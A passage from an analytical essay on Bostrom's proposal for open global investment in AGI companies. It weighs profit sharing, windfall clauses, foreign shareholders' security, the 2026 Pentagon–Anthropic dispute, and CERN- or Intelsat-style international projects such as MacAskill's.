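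That tax would not apply to anyone in Wei Dai's complaint. At the offer price, each Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, a fiftieth of the threshold. The founders have voluntarily pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the class F share lets them keep their majority of the general vote afterwards. Bostrom's appeal to existing rules also supports only part of his plan. A presumption against changing the rules after the fact is a reason to leave old stakes alone, but he also wants governments to promise investors more protection than they have now, including pledges against special taxes on AGI companies.

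Other readers proposed compromises. One suggested making companies legally liable for near misses and requiring them to carry insurance, so that developers would pay for the danger they created. This would fit the model easily, since the host government makes the rules. Another would accept open investment only if existing owners' shares were massively diluted, so that a few early holders couldn't dominate the vote. A company can dilute its owners by selling new shares at a fair price, but a government that forced the same result without compensation would be carrying out the expropriation Bostrom wants to rule out.

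Managers or controlling owners could also take more than their shares entitle them to by diverting a company's value to themselves, which is called tunnelling. AGI offers new ways to do this. The reader who raised the problem gave the example of xAI, which he accused of slanting its chatbot Grok towards the Republican Party, presumably to influence its users. Wide ownership does not spread political influence, because shareholders get no share of it. Bostrom replied that officials do such things too, but that leaves open which group would do more harm. The reader wondered whether measures of corruption could settle the question, and Bostrom doubted that the academic literature would help much. Voters and courts can sometimes remove a corrupt official, whereas Anthropic's public shareholders could not remove a director if the founders and trustees wanted to keep him.

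### People who cannot afford shares

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, and calls this unfortunate. But he argues that they would probably have even less under an American national project or a private company that sold no shares to the public. He adds that governments, sovereign wealth funds, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and then let those people decide democratically how to use the votes.

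The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a national project with a modest foreign aid budget could do more for a family without savings than the right to buy stock. A fund could buy shares for such families, but $100 of shares for each of a billion people would cost $100 billion, more than Anthropic's whole public offering raised. If the shares then rose tenfold, each person would have $1,000. Bostrom mentions proposals for governments to borrow money and invest it in AI, but poor countries pay high interest and could least afford the loss if the shares fell. Buying early would be cheaper, though the price has already risen a great deal.

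### Does the model meet the common good principle?

Bostrom mentions neither the common good principle nor a windfall clause in version 1.0 or version 1.11 of the paper. The closest he comes is a passage about an ideal world in which all of humanity cooperates for the common good. He writes that people should favour such cooperation whenever they can, but should also prepare second-best options in case it proves unachievable. Open investment is one of those options, and he claims only that it would spread influence and profits "somewhat more broadly" than the most realistic alternatives.

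Open investment falls short of the common good principle Bostrom set out in 2014. The principle requires AGI to benefit everyone, but open investment only lets people buy shares. Bostrom and colleagues used the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village to explain why everyone deserves compensation for the risk from AGI. She owns no shares and has no claim on anyone who does. She may gain from cheaper products, new medicines or her government's taxes on richer citizens, but these benefits are not guaranteed, and she might get them under a national project too.

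Bostrom considers the possibility that she might still get a share through gifts. If AGI leads to the settlement of space, the gains could be so large that a tiny gift would be enough for everybody. For example, if one slightly generous person ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, that is one galaxy, which at 100 billion stars would provide about 12 stars for each person alive. He thinks it plausible that the major investors in AI include at least one such person. Charities that own part of an AI company could make similar gifts, and so could governments through foreign aid.

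The argument depends on gains on that scale, since 0.1% of Anthropic at its offer price comes to about 18 cents per person. It also depends on there being many large owners. If each had an independent 5% chance of being generous, a hundred owners would almost certainly include a generous one, while a single owner would have only that 5% chance. But the argument favours neither open investment nor a national project, because 340 million American citizens would surely include a generous person too. Bostrom himself acknowledges that other claimants to the cosmos might exist, that people might behave differently after such an upheaval, and that the prospect may seem too fanciful to calm anyone who fears being left out. Even without these problems, the girl would be receiving a gift that the owner could refuse her, whereas the principle was supposed to make sharing a duty.

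A windfall clause would give her a firmer claim, and an open company could adopt one without changing the rest of the model. AGI Corp would write the promise into its charter before selling shares. Investors would know that part of any enormous profit belonged to humanity and would pay a little less for the stock, so nobody could call the later payments expropriation. The company would also need an independent body that could receive the money and had the right to sue for it.

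A windfall clause could reduce inequality substantially. Under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company whose profits reached 5% of world output would owe about 16% of them. In a world economy of $120 trillion, that is about $117 a year for every person. If that money were divided equally among everyone, and the remaining profits were distributed in line with share ownership at a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the overall coefficient would fall to about 0.76. For an American national project that shared the same 16% with the whole world, it would fall from 0.96 to 0.80. Adopting the clause would therefore reduce inequality about three times as much as choosing open investment over a national project.

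The best time for a company to promise to share its profits with everyone is before outsiders invest, because investors may object to giving up profits they have already paid for. Anthropic already has outside investors. It has set aside shares for its public benefit fund, but it has not promised the money to everyone. At the offer price, those shares are worth about $70 billion, or less than $9 for each person alive.

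## Would rival states trust it, and would an international project be better?

Foreign ownership can reassure a rival state only if the rival expects to keep its stake. Suppose China bought a tenth of AGI Corp, the single American company in Bostrom's main example. If Chinese leaders thought the US government would seize the company or cancel their stake once AGI arrived, they would have little reason to slow their own programme.

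A government could be strongly tempted to seize an AGI company. Bostrom notes that American arms makers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. AGI companies could try the same, but they would employ few people for their size, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment. Huge profits would make seizing them even more tempting.

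### Pledges, assets abroad and shared keys

The easiest safeguard is a public pledge by American leaders not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. They could later write these promises into laws and treaties. The company could also keep some data centres, intellectual property and copies of its models abroad, so that a government that seized it would not get everything. Bostrom compares this to how oil and mining companies protect themselves in unstable countries. Companies that build expensive infrastructure in such countries also bring in prominent local families as partners, and he hopes that influential Americans who own AGI shares would defend the company in the same way.

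These safeguards have limits. A model stored abroad may survive an American seizure, but the host country could seize it, and spies would have another place to steal it from. American co-investors would resist a seizure that hit every shareholder, but they might lose nothing from a measure aimed only at Chinese shareholders.

Bostrom also suggests a shared off switch. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while messages from at least N countries kept arriving. Halting the data centres would take M − N + 1 countries. With nine countries and N set at 4, any six could do it, because only three would still be sending messages. The countries could withhold their messages until the United States respected their rights.

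A host government would probably hesitate to let foreigners switch off computers that its economy and perhaps its armed forces relied on. It could protect itself by choosing the key holders. If Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan held four of the nine keys, the other five countries could not shut the computers down without help from an American ally. This would make the plan easier for the United States to accept, but it would reassure China less, because China would have to rely on American allies for protection against America.

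The switch would also have to keep working during the seizure it is meant to deter. Soldiers who occupied a data centre could try to remove the switch or copy the models to other machines. Foreign governments would need to trust that the hardware could stop the state that controlled the building from doing either.

### Are property rights safer than treaties?

In an appendix to version 1.11, Bostrom argues that the United States has often found it easier to break promises to other governments than to take private property. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 and 1944 that atomic cooperation would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the cooperation, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

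A treaty ratified by the Senate is stronger, but the United States has broken such treaties too. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but the US military seized the land after prospectors found gold there. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute, which leaves the other country with no remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. Foreign shareholders can sue under it, and an ordinary statute cannot repeal it.

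Bostrom gives some counterexamples. During the Great Depression, the government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this five to four. Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War, and in 1988 Congress granted each survivor $20,000 in reparations. Sanctions laws have also let the government freeze or seize foreign assets during national security crises. Bostrom considers such cases exceptional, but a rival state would worry most about its shares during that kind of crisis.

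The Fort Laramie case also shows the limits of compensation. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the Black Hills illegally and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion, because they want the land back. Britain's loss in 1946 was similar, because it wanted the technology, not money. If it had owned shares in the Manhattan Project, a court might have ordered the United States to pay for them, but probably not to share the bomb.

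An AGI investor could face the same problem. Compensation for seized shares would replace their value, but not the votes attached to them or access to the company's technology. The government can also exclude foreigners without seizing anything. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign purchases of large stakes, cap foreign ownership, and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom accepts that countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, might need special waivers to invest.

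His basic model also lets the United States keep its export controls. None of the pledges he suggests would require the sale of AGI services to countries that own shares. China could own 20% of AGI Corp and receive its share of the dividends, but still be unable to buy the company's best product.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how much pressure a government can put on an AI company without taking its shares. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days in February to allow all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers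 that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. No shareholders lost their shares, but the government had tried to force Anthropic to give up limits that the company considered necessary for safety. Bostrom's model relies on the company's freedom to refuse as one of its two vetoes.

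Two courts reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. The California ruling was still in effect at the time.

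Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

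The episode offers investors some reassurance, since Anthropic won one of its two cases against the government in less than six months and still listed at $1.5 trillion in November. But in April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed the military's needs during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If American judges defer to the military when an American company complains, a Chinese shareholder could hardly expect better treatment in a crisis over Taiwan.

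### Would shares slow a race with China?

One reader on LessWrong doubted that the model could work in China, the second most likely home of a leading AGI company, citing weaker property rights, more state and Communist Party interference, and less independent corporate governance. Bostrom replied that these problems make a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. A Chinese company would fit his model only if foreign investors could rely on their rights, and he thought such a company would be better than a Chinese national project or a company whose investors lacked that protection.

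The reply is logically sound, but feasibility was one of Bostrom's three reasons for proposing the model. If the model is realistic only in the United States, Chinese investors could own part of the American project while Americans had no secure stake in a Chinese one, and so no financial reason to welcome its success.

Bostrom writes that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects, though shares might make those projects less urgent or smaller. A rival that could not buy advanced AI would still fear falling behind militarily, however large its dividends.

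The two-team race used earlier to illustrate his 2014 model shows roughly how large the effect is. In that race, a team gained 0.30 by trimming its safety level. If it already owned a fifth of its rival, the maximum Bostrom suggests for any one country, its expected payoff without trimming would rise from 0.40 to 0.48, so the gain from trimming would fall by about a quarter, to 0.22. That still leaves a large temptation to trim, and the example counts only money.

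Bostrom thinks shares might matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. A great power might then slow down on its own and rely on the project it partly owned. Fear would be the main reason, though a share of the profits could make the decision easier to defend at home. He also argues that rivals would have more reason to race against an American national project or a closed company, since they would gain less if it succeeded. This seems right, but an international project could also offer them a share, with more control.

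### CERN and Intelsat

CERN, the European physics laboratory, built and runs the Large Hadron Collider on behalf of its member states. Intelsat was a Washington-based consortium of states that built a worldwide satellite network. Its members invested money, received a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gained power over time.

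| | Open investment | CERN-style project | Intelsat-style project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, using existing companies | Slow to set up and perhaps to run | Slow to set up by treaty |
| Funding | Mostly private investors | Governments | Governments, which expect a return |
| Secrecy | Company security and government vetting | Difficult with staff from many countries | Difficult if many countries take part |
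| Legitimacy | Weaker, because a foreign company leads | Stronger | Stronger |
| Taxation | Mainly benefits the host country | Depends on the agreement | Members could negotiate an exemption |
| Power to stop competitors | Requires separate measures | Requires a binding agreement | Requires a binding agreement |

Secrecy matters more for AGI than for physics, whose results don't need to be kept from spies. Bostrom asks how a CERN-style project could prevent theft if its staff came from all over the world and perhaps had diplomatic protection. He also doubts that it could work as fast as a company. An Intelsat-style project would be closer to open global investment, but governments might struggle to pay for it, and private investors would have no personal reason to defend it.

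No version would by itself stop competitors. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded to Intelsat by building their own network, Intersputnik. A joint AGI project would need its members to ban rival projects at home, and Bostrom sees little political will for that now. If there were enough, he suggests, states might also agree to leave the work to a single American company in which they could all invest. But he concedes that they might be more willing to give up their own projects for a joint one. This matters because a government could more easily tell its citizens that it had joined an international body than that it had bought stock in a foreign company.

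Bostrom grants that an Intelsat-style project could suit other countries better. They might regard an official collaboration between governments as a more dignified and legitimate way to bring humanity into a new era. They might also keep more of the profits. If AGI Corp earned $1 trillion and paid the 21% US federal corporate tax, a country with a 10% stake would have a claim on $79 billion instead of $100 billion. The United States could offer foreign investors a tax concession, but Bostrom thinks they would be more likely to get one in an Intelsat-style agreement.

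### The case for a joint monopoly

In 2025, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for governing AGI. MacAskill's later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is much more concrete, although he calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. He wants a project that has at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and that no single country can use to become dictator over the others. The monopoly would let developers pause for months during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking them. Open investment offers a similar pause only in the OGI-1 version, in which one country hosts and regulates the only leading company.

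Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, which would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The United States could therefore block a deployment alone, but would need the consent of at least five other founders to approve one.

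The founders would also divide the encrypted model among themselves, if this proved technically possible, and six would have to agree before anyone could use it. Any four could therefore block its use, whereas it takes six to halt the data centres in the earlier example of Bostrom's switch. MacAskill would put half the computing power outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. A state that seized a running data centre might find a way around these measures, as it might with Bostrom's.

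MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will demand checks on the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If one leader in ten does, and their ambitions are unrelated, the chance that a majority of nine leaders do is less than one in a thousand. Authoritarian movements can spread between countries, so the real chance would be higher, but a president who wanted to be a dictator would still face more obstacles than in a national project.

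The plan does less to stop a race with China. China would not be a founder, although MacAskill would encourage it to join and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make joining easier. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive limited access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a reserved 10% of the equity. If every country qualified, China's share would be about 0.9% of the project, though it could join and buy more. The sovereignty promise addresses a rival's fears more directly than dividends do, but China would have to believe it. Countries that refused the offer would lose all AI-related trade with the project. MacAskill acknowledges that China is less likely to join than it would be if the United Nations ran the project, and that its absence could lead to racing or conflict.

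MacAskill also worries that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent or slow, and that centralisation could lead to abuses of power that well-regulated private companies would avoid. He wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and thinks the largest could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Runs that large would bring AGI sooner, which he would accept in exchange for more control over the final stages of development.

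The United States would have to agree to all this while its own companies lead the field. MacAskill suggests that partners could offer money, talent and secure chip supplies, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. He admits such threats are far from today's politics, but says they would become more plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion soon.

Bostrom would start with a company under ordinary law and add a treaty when one became politically possible. That avoids waiting for governments to agree, but it may weaken the eventual treaty. As an American company gets closer to AGI, the United States needs partners less and has less reason to give them any control.
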